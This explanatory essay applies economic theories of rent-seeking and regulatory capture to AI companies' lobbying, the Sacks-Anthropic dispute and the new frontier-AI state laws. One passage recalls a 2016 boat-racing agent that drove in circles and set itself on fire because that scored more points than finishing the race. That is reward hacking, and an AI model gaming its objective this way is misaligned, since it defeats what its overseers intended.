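# Public good or rent-seeking? How to judge AI companies' lobbying and safety advocacy

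## What does it mean to call a company's request for regulation rent-seeking?

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios article, reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of several of the largest artificial intelligence companies asked for limits on their own work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan for legislation that would let the government block the training or release of a model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

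All of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. They describe the rules they ask for as protecting the public from harm, which is a public-interest framing. Their critics suspect rent-seeking, which in economics means spending effort to gain income through political favour, such as a rule that hampers rivals, rather than by producing something of value. Economists developed the theory of rent-seeking mostly between 1967 and 1983, using cases like oil quotas, import licences and Sunday liquor laws. The accusation against AI companies is hard to judge without this theory.

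### The public-interest theory

In the older and more favorable account of regulation, governments step in where markets fail. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, list externalities, information asymmetries and coordination failures among the problems regulation can address, and each has a plausible version in AI.

An externality is a cost that falls on somebody outside the transaction. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital pays, while the developer and its ordinary customers do not, so the developer has too little reason to spend money on safeguards. An information asymmetry arises when a seller knows more about a product than the buyer does. Few buyers can tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, and a developer that can't prove its care can't charge for it. (The developers'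 own knowledge has limits too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them.)

Coordination failure matters most for the present dispute. Suppose two developers would each like three more months to test a new model, but only if the other also waits, because whichever waits alone will lose customers. Both release early, though each would have preferred that both wait. A law binding both would give them what they wanted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, "or required", to hold it back. A private agreement is a poor substitute for a requirement because rivals can break it and even modest cooperation may be illegal. Ball points out that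 companies that share safety information directly with one another risk violating antitrust law, so they need a government or another third party as an intermediary.

On this theory, it makes sense for a company to ask for a rule on itself, even out of self-interest. It may want the rule because caution is expensive when only one firm practises it.

### Rents, and what the contest for them costs

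In economics, a rent is income above what a person or resource could earn in its next best use. If a city caps the number of taxis, each taxi licence brings its holder a rent. Economists once treated that money as a transfer from passengers to drivers and counted only the trips people no longer took at the higher price as a loss. Losses measured this way looked tiny. According to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, the economist Arnold Harberger estimated the loss from monopoly in the United States in the 1950s at around 0.1% of national product.

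Tullock (1967), in *The Welfare Costs of Monopolies, Tariffs, and Theft*, was uneasy with such results because they implied that practices economists normally deplore hardly matter. He compared these practices with theft. A stolen radio still works in the thief's house, so the theft by itself is a transfer. But the thief has bought tools, the householder has bought locks, and both have spent time they could have used productively. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, states the general principle that transfers become social costs when people use up real resources to capture them.

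Seven years after Tullock, Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* gave the activity its name and a formal model. Krueger studied import licensing, and an invented example reproduces her main result. Suppose a farm worker grows food worth 100 a year. The government restricts imports to what ten licensed traders can handle, and scarcity raises each trader's income to 150. Each licence therefore carries a rent of 50, or 500 for all ten. Farm workers leave the land to compete for licences until the average income in the trade, including those who fail to get a licence, falls to the farm wage of 100. That happens at fifteen people, since the ten licence-holders earn a total of 1,500 and the other five earn nothing. Those five would have grown food worth 500, so the contest has reduced output by as much as the licences are worth, without adding any imports.

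Krueger proves that this equality holds generally if the competition is open and farm productivity stays constant, and that the loss comes on top of the ordinary damage from restricting trade. In practice, people compete in ways other than queuing. Where officials hand out licences in proportion to factory capacity, manufacturers build capacity that stands idle. Elsewhere, business people travel to the capital, bribe officials or hire officials' relatives. Krueger estimated the rents at 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and the rents from import licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968.

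Those figures measure the prizes. Henderson, in an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking, notes that Krueger did not estimate how much of the prize money contestants used up competing for it, and that Tullock later thought, tentatively, that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large. The waste also depends on the number of contestants. In a model Tullock published in 1980, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two firms competing for a $100 million privilege would each do best to spend $25 million if the other does the same, which wastes half the prize. Ten firms would waste $90 million in total. Frontier AI has few firms, so their spending on lobbying is probably a smaller worry than the harm a bad rule could do once in force.

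It is also not obvious which spending counts as waste. A critic writing for the Independent Institute sees no waste in a prudent owner buying a lock. Similarly, a company that pays staff to explain a hazard to legislators is producing useful information if the hazard is real but not if it is imaginary, and the spending looks the same in both cases. Asking the lobbyists won't settle the question because, as Krueger remarks, most people who seek rents don't see themselves as doing so.

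### Stigler and the idea of capture

Krueger's traders compete for a restriction that already exists. Stigler had addressed the origin of such restrictions in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them and that it operates primarily for their benefit. Besides cash, he thought, an industry wants the state to keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and help fix prices.

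Stigler's best illustration is the quotas that then limited oil imports into the United States. They cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. The oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but it didn't ask for that because new refiners would have entered the business to claim a share of any subsidy, whereas quotas kept the gains with existing firms. The official reason for the quotas was national defence. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, since the treasury would have collected the profits. It is useful to test any proposed rule the same way, by accepting its stated purpose and asking whether a cheaper policy, less convenient for the rule's sponsors, would achieve it as well.

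Voters had little reason to fight it. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion came to about $25 each, and hardly anyone studies petroleum policy to save $25, whereas the refiners had every reason to study it. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, traces this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

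Stigler's statistical evidence is more mixed than his thesis suggests. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana plainly protected the railways: they set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, though, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. Heavy trucks ruin bad roads, so the limits reflected a legitimate public concern as well as private interests. He also admitted that his results on occupational licensing were "not robust", and a later critic in ProMarket says that he "overclaims" with the words "as a rule".

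Stigler found that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. He thought this pattern was typical, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. His finding doesn't fit well with the usual view that the largest companies write the rules. Sacks's complaint is about a conflict within an industry, between large laboratories and start-ups, and we can't tell from Stigler's theory alone which side will win.

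Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, nonetheless concludes that companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them, because the benefits of a poorly designed restriction go to a few while its costs are spread across many. That is a reasonable default, but it is little help in judging a particular bill, and it applies equally when a company lobbies for a weak law or for none.

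Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made it famous. Later scholars have had to define it. In a 2006 review, Ernesto Dal Bó separated a broad sense, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that supervise them. In the broad sense, almost all successful lobbying is capture, so calling it capture is barely a criticism. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which requires that regulation has moved, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and worked for it. Anyone who alleges capture in this sense needs some account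 of what the public interest required. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, in which the industry has bent a rule that still does some good.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation towards its private benefit, which can result in too much regulation or too little. A plan that no legislature has passed cannot yet meet the stricter standard, so calling Amodei's proposals regulatory capture is a prediction.

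### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company's request for regulation is, by itself, weak evidence of public spirit, because the history of regulation suggests that businesses sometimes want it. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls joining a federal agency in 1976 to review proposed regulations and expecting industry to side with him against the costly ones. Company representatives did not always oppose them, and some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. Yandle traces industry's support for regulation back to the weavers of medieval London, who got a clause into Magna Carta that held all cloth in the realm to the London standard. VandeHei and Allen, by contrast, find the AI companies' pleas for regulation remarkable because, they say, most businesses have always fought limits on competition.

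Yandle's explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists openly campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them too, because the laws shut down their competitors one day a week. Politicians can use both the Baptists' public justification and the bootleggers' money.

Yandle's later essay *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* adds that the two groups care about different parts of a law. Baptists might gladly ban drinking on Sundays as well as sales, but bootleggers would not, since they need customers. The details of a law therefore reveal who supports it for commercial reasons. Yandle's main example is the 1977 amendments to the American Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned clean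 coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the west. A limit on emissions would have let each plant find the cheapest way to comply.

Yandle tells these stories as a sceptic of regulation, but his theory doesn't support many readers' use of "bootlegger" as a verdict on the rule itself. Whether Sunday closing reduces drunkenness or merely moves drinkers to worse liquor doesn't depend on whether a bootlegger paid for the campaign or the Baptists were sincere. A commercial supporter is a reason to read the clauses closely, especially those that treat new and existing firms differently or prescribe one technology. AI strains the analogy because a single company may both make the moral case for a rule and stand to profit from it. That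 makes the company's motives harder to judge, but it doesn't change what the rule would do.

### Motive, effect and truth

We therefore need to ask separately why a company wants a rule, what the rule would do, and whether the danger it warns of is real. Yandle's account of the northern spotted owl shows how much the answers can differ. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators restricted logging in the forests of the American Pacific Northwest to protect the bird. The timber company Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to search for owl habitat, though not on its own land. The restrictions covered 320,000 acres of Weyerhaeuser's timber, but they also closed more than five million acres of federal timber to logging. Lumber prices rose sharply, and the company earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year before.

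Weyerhaeuser's motive seems to have had little to do with protecting owls. But the US Fish and Wildlife Service had listed the owl as threatened in 1990, and whether that listing was correct didn't depend on Weyerhaeuser's finances. The result was protected habitat and more expensive lumber, and people will weigh those differently. Many supporters of the scrubber rule, by contrast, had no money at stake, and sulphur pollution was a real problem, but the law they got was needlessly expensive and favoured dirty coal.

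The AI dispute mixes the same questions. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." That is a claim about whether the fears are justified. His remark that start-ups could not afford Amodei's rules is about the rules' effect. Either claim could be right without the other, because a law can needlessly crush small developers even if the danger is grave, or cost them very little even if the danger is imaginary.

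Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is driving a race to the bottom, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He also notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want Amodei or the industry to set the pace. His objection would hold even if Amodei were sincere and the danger real, because it is about who should have the power to decide.

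## Who accuses AI companies of lobbying for themselves, and what do they allege?

People who accuse AI companies of lobbying for themselves often disagree about what the companies want. Some allege that the companies want strict rules that only large firms can afford. Safety advocates allege almost the reverse, that companies use a reputation for caution to get weak rules. Other critics think the talk of catastrophe is meant to sell products and shares. Still others, including Karpf, object to companies choosing their own supervisor. Critics have called most of this "regulatory capture", which makes it easy to miss that evidence for one accusation can be evidence against another.

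### Strict rules that keep out rivals

This accusation became familiar in 2023. That May, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability. Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that cast AI executives as Yandle's bootleggers, hoping for a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competition. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture.

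A licence costs a small applicant proportionally more than a large one. Licensing could also in effect ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers can't control what people do with them after release, so they couldn't comply if an agency required that control. Altman replied at the time that regulation should apply only above a threshold of capability and exempt start-ups and open-source developers below it. That is a fair answer about small firms but a weaker one about open-weight models, because a good enough open model would cross any such threshold.

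LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used AI. When Senator Chris Murphy expressed concern, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," according to Fortune. He also questioned whether the danger is real, calling the studies behind such warnings "dubious". Anthropic's hopes for legislation don't affect whether the attack happened as it described.

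### Sacks and Clark

The best-known version of the accusation began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 431*). He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark thinks that with AI we turn on the light and find real creatures, which their makers do not fully understand. He describes himself as "deeply afraid", but his requests are mild. He does not call for licences in the speech, but wants the public to force AI companies to disclose data on employment and users' mental health, along with details of systems that pursue the wrong goals.

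Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Much of the quarrel is over state AI laws. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on them, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow innovation. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a major California bill. The bill, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to "sneak in AI laws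 for the entire country" (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

Clark called the attack "perplexing". In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard and backed the state bill only because Congress had made no progress. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He also thought moderate rules now might prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that nuclear power faced.

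A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, added two arguments. The first was that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also argued that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". This second argument is weaker, because most of those customers presumably build products on Anthropic's models, whereas the accusation is about the few young companies that train competing ones. A company trying to burden small rivals would hardly propose exempting them, although a start-up that succeeds will eventually outgrow the exemption.

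In March 2026 Sacks changed his argument. On the podcast *All-In*, he complained that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies must ask Washington before they release models or sell AI chips abroad, according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative watchdog site. He allowed that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological rather than a wish to freeze out competitors. "Regardless," he said, "I do think it is a form of regulatory capture", because such rules help big companies and create barriers newcomers can't overcome.

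Sacks seemed not to notice how much he was conceding. A company that asks for a rule because it believes in the rule is not rent-seeking, even if the rule later makes it money. Nor does it meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, which requires that the industry intended to bend regulation towards itself. His remaining claim, that permits would shut out new companies, is a prediction that anyone can examine without guessing at Amodei's private motives. The concession was not entirely new. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes Sacks as already alleging in October 2025 that Anthropic was using capture to force "woke AI" on the public, which is an ideological motive.

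### The argument in 2026

The dispute resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's claim is weak evidence because it is hearsay from unnamed people.

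Amodei's own reply, a long post on X, was about regulation instead. He rejected the idea that society must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely without any. He compared regulation to a court system, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people better than mob justice. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemption in SB 53, Anthropic's objection to the lower threshold in the earlier California bill SB 1047, and its support for testing the strongest models more rigorously than others. He also wanted any slowdown to apply only to the very best models, so that companies behind the frontier could catch up.

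If that description is accurate, Amodei is asking for roughly the opposite of what a bootlegger would want. Sacks was unpersuaded and predicted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He expected models to be stuck in queues while Chinese developers faced no such delay. Kahn thought the comparison backfired because most people support licensing drivers. He added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules that big chains probably find easier to follow.

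Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in the spring of 2026 Sacks's own side, the administration, was quietly reviving government review of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had mocked. Amodei welcomed the reported plan. The officials probably had their own reasons for the change, since they had spent a year denouncing Anthropic and were unlikely to adopt the idea as a favour to it, though a suspicious reader could conclude that the lobbying had worked.

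In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that the leading companies slow down together. Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel". Left-wing critics of big business had a similar suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Competitors who agree to release products later do resemble a cartel, whatever their reason. But a cartel profits only if outsiders can't supply what its members hold back. A slowdown that left everyone else free to catch up would therefore work poorly as a cartel, so it is important how a plan treats the companies just behind the leaders, especially those with open-weight models.

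Conservative columnists say Amodei's programme would treat open-weight models badly. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, identifies open-source restrictions as the programme's first pillar and compares them to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. Like Sacks in March, the article makes its argument "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations". Amodei answers that good rules would leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. These positions could be compatible in principle, since rules could leave room for open-weight models in general and still block the best ones.

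Erick Erickson offers a more useful test in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He says that in his essay, Amodei calls for disclosure and outside audits but never mentions product liability. A large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit, while liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic real money. Erickson's test is much like Stigler's test of the oil quotas. But one omission in one essay is weak evidence. A record of the company lobbying against liability bills, or for narrower exemptions, would be much stronger.

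Erickson is less convincing about the safety movement. He cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Groups that receive money through a fund linked to an Anthropic investor were among the first to spread Coxon's post, and Erickson complains that Anthropic's owners also pay for the campaign to regulate the company. But people who fear AI might well both fund safety groups and invest in the developer they think most careful. If they were only after profit, it would be strange for them to promote a resignation like Coxon's shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

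### Fear as advertising

Critics accuse Anthropic of warning about AI's dangers to advertise how powerful its products are. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes this as the "doom marketing" accusation, that Anthropic hypes its products "as so good that they're bad". The timing of a June 2026 blog post encouraged the accusation, because Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development just after filing confidentially to go public. Conservatives and the left have both mocked the pattern. Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* calls it "doom trolling" and points to the valuation of nearly $1 trillion that Anthropic was seeking. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* mocks Amodei for planning to stop the products that are making him rich from wiping everyone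 out.

Axios suggested during the dispute with Sacks that Anthropic's work on regulation might also benefit the company by helping it recruit researchers who care about safety.

On *All-In*, Baker made the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to data centres and making business harder for the whole industry. Amodei replied that AI leaders' warnings were not the main cause of the public's dislike, which he called "a crisis of trust", and that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not cure it. He thought the most accurate criticism was that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Baker and the people who speak of doom marketing disagree about the commercial effect of such warnings, so they can't both treat it as obvious. Both could still be partly right, since a frightening claim might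 impress one company's investors and also damage the industry's standing with voters.

Several observers who know the industry well think the fear is real. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges from years of weighing corporate claims that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He sees a real philosophical disagreement with Sacks, who expects AI to improve gradually and keep needing human supervision, whereas Clark thinks it may learn to improve itself. This is a reporter's impression, but older evidence supports the same view. Clark recalls that in December 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI, they published an example of an AI agent in a boat-racing game. The agent had learned to drive in circles and set itself on fire because this scored more points than finishing the race. Amodei said at the time that the boat "explains the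 safety problem". Anthropic did not yet exist, and neither man had a chatbot to promote. The episode doesn't rule out a commercial reason for warnings in 2026, but it makes it hard to believe that they invented the worry for that reason.

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), Karpf agrees that the warnings are not just marketing hype, but he doesn't think this is a reason to believe them. He notes that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement centred on reasoning and on risks from AI, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it independently. He thinks Amodei believes what he says, but that Altman and Elon Musk do not. To support the accusation that any of them uses warnings as advertising, a critic would have to show that the warnings are timed to commercial events, or that the company describes the danger differently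 to investors and legislators.

### A reputation for safety and weak rules

Some of Anthropic's sharpest critics think AI is at least as dangerous as Amodei says, and accuse him of asking for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* bases this argument on his own forecast. Amodei wanted transparency laws first, so that the evidence they produced could justify stricter laws later. But he also expected "powerful AI", with all its risks, within one or two years. SB 53, a light disclosure law, did not pass until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If a light law took that long, binding rules would probably arrive after the danger did.

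In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei essentially commits himself to racing and rules out doing much about it, arguing that others will go ahead regardless. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator quoted by Albergotti, calls Anthropic one of the worst offenders at "tractability washing", which means making the safety problem look more solvable than it is. Shapira argues that if a company known for caution is building AI, everyone else will think it acceptable too. He accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but thinks this makes the company's mission hypocritical, because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem.

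Amodei has defended the gradual approach. He argued that laws written before anyone understood the risks were likely to create pointless paperwork and miss the most serious dangers, whereas disclosure would let legislators target the risks that turned out to be real. By June 2026 he was asking for the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of models it considers too risky. Transparency advocates could say this shows the gradual approach working as intended. Transformer's objection about time still applies, because Amodei's request did not itself give the government that power.

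Sacks and these safety advocates describe opposite failures, sometimes of the same law. SB 53 was part of what Sacks called a frenzy that hurt start-ups, while Transformer called it "relatively light touch". Either complaint can be described as "capture", so the word alone doesn't make clear which is meant. Both could be correct if a law imposed heavy costs on small companies and did nothing for safety, just as the scrubber rule was expensive and favoured dirty coal. But someone who makes both accusations about one bill needs evidence for each.

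Evidence for one accusation can also be irrelevant to the other or count against it. When Amodei objected to the low threshold in SB 1047, he was asking to exempt more small companies, which counts against the idea that he wanted to crush them. A safety advocate could read the same objection as an attempt to narrow a strong bill. The strongest evidence that a company sought weak rules would be proof that it praised regulation in public but privately asked legislators to remove the penalties, or that it supported a mild federal law because that law would override stricter state ones. Neither would support Sacks's accusation.

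### Choosing the supervisor

Karpf's main complaint is about power. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like access" to its offices and systems. He named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose severe fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply to Anthropic, and that those who earn as much will depend on the people who fund Anthropic. He expects the evaluators to be less like bank supervisors than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before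 the energy company collapsed in scandal.

Karpf sees a pattern in the rest of the plan as well. Amodei wants government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the new rules would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. That suspicion is reasonable, but an honest company would also adopt the practices it thought right and then ask for everyone to follow them. Karpf's better point is that alternatives exist that the companies did not design. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he concludes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

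Unlike Sacks, most people who make this accusation want regulation. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) objects that Anthropic is "trying to write its own laws" and dismisses a draft bill that the company took to Congress that October as "a bad joke".

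Other developers have drawn the same objection. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Its reviews of new models would be voluntary at first, but could later become a condition of selling them. Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Certification favours companies that already have many lawyers and security staff, and critics feared that either scheme could entrench the largest developers.

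Sacks also distrusts the evaluators, but he worries that they will serve Anthropic by restraining others, whereas Karpf worries that they will be too weak to restrain Anthropic. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research.

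Karpf overstates the case when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked Congress to make outside audits compulsory, and he had already called in June for the government to have the power to block risky models. Karpf's criticism fits Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for a law much better. The blogger SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which gives METR good reason to avoid displeasing the company.

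## Would the rules that AI companies ask for keep out competitors?

Sacks predicts that safety rules would shut out new AI companies. Whether they would depends a lot on details that rarely come up in the public debate, such as whether a rule applies only to companies above a certain revenue and whether a company must wait for approval before it can sell anything.

### How a rule raises rivals' costs

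A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more, as the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose a large company makes a product for $6 a unit and its small rivals make it for $9. Customers need some of the rivals' output, so the price is $9 and the large company earns $3 a unit. A new rule then adds $1 a unit to the large company's costs and $3 to the rivals'. If customers still need the rivals' output, the price rises to $12 and the large company earns $5 a unit. The large company therefore has good reason to campaign for the rule, even though it can truthfully say that the rule raises its costs.

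In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company accused the biggest mine operators of agreeing with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The big mines used more machinery and fewer miners per ton of coal, so high wages hurt them less.

The main worry with AI is fixed costs, which don't grow with sales. A developer needs much the same lawyers, testers and paperwork whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that these cost $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 2% for one that takes in $500 million, and 50% for one that takes in $20 million. The smallest company would probably close or never open. Sacks's complaint is based on this arithmetic, and the arithmetic is correct.

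If companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt, the $20 million company pays nothing, and the heaviest burden falls on firms just above the threshold. Their cost is 2% of revenue, a hundred times the giant's share. This is a problem for competition, because a company of that size is usually a more serious challenger than a tiny one.

The threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. A firm with revenue of $499 million that sells another $2 million worth of services incurs $10 million in new costs. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs $50 million in additional revenue to cover those costs. French firms respond to a similar threshold in labour law, where many rules apply only from 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that unusually many stopped just short of 50 employees.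 They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

An ambitious AI developer has less reason to stop growing. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. A company that hopes for even a fraction of that growth won't turn away customers to save $10 million.

### What the state laws require

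California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws for frontier developers that use the same two tests. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Its developer takes on heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table draws on the text of the California law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and on two summaries by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

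| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Every frontier developer | Basic report on each new model; serious incidents reported within 15 days | Basic report on each new model; serious incidents reported within 72 hours | Basic report on each new model; serious incidents reported within 72 hours |
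| Additional duties above $500 million | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | As in California, plus a filing every two years and a fee | As in California (framework from 2028), plus a yearly filing, a fee and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

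The safety duties concern only catastrophic risk. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The other two laws use similar definitions.

Amodei wrote in August that SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. For SB 53 this is a slight exaggeration. Whatever its revenue, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish the basic report, tell the state about serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. But the report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which most companies would put on their websites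 anyway. California's civil fines apply only to large developers, though an employee can sue a small one for retaliation. An estimate of $10 million a year would be far too high for such a company.

Most start-ups don't train frontier models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the company itself used, so a company that adapts someone else's model isn't covered unless it uses a similar amount to do so.

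New York's law originally defined large developers by how much computation they used, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The legislature then adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The revenue test helps young companies that spend heavily on training before they have many customers. It also means a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product yet has only the light duties, which is good for competition but harder to defend as a safety policy.

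The large developers' costs may also be lower than they look. According to the preamble to SB 53, the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required what they were already doing. A newcomer that crosses $500 million in revenue must write its first framework, though it can copy the good parts of its rivals' frameworks. The caps on fines favour big companies more clearly, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion.

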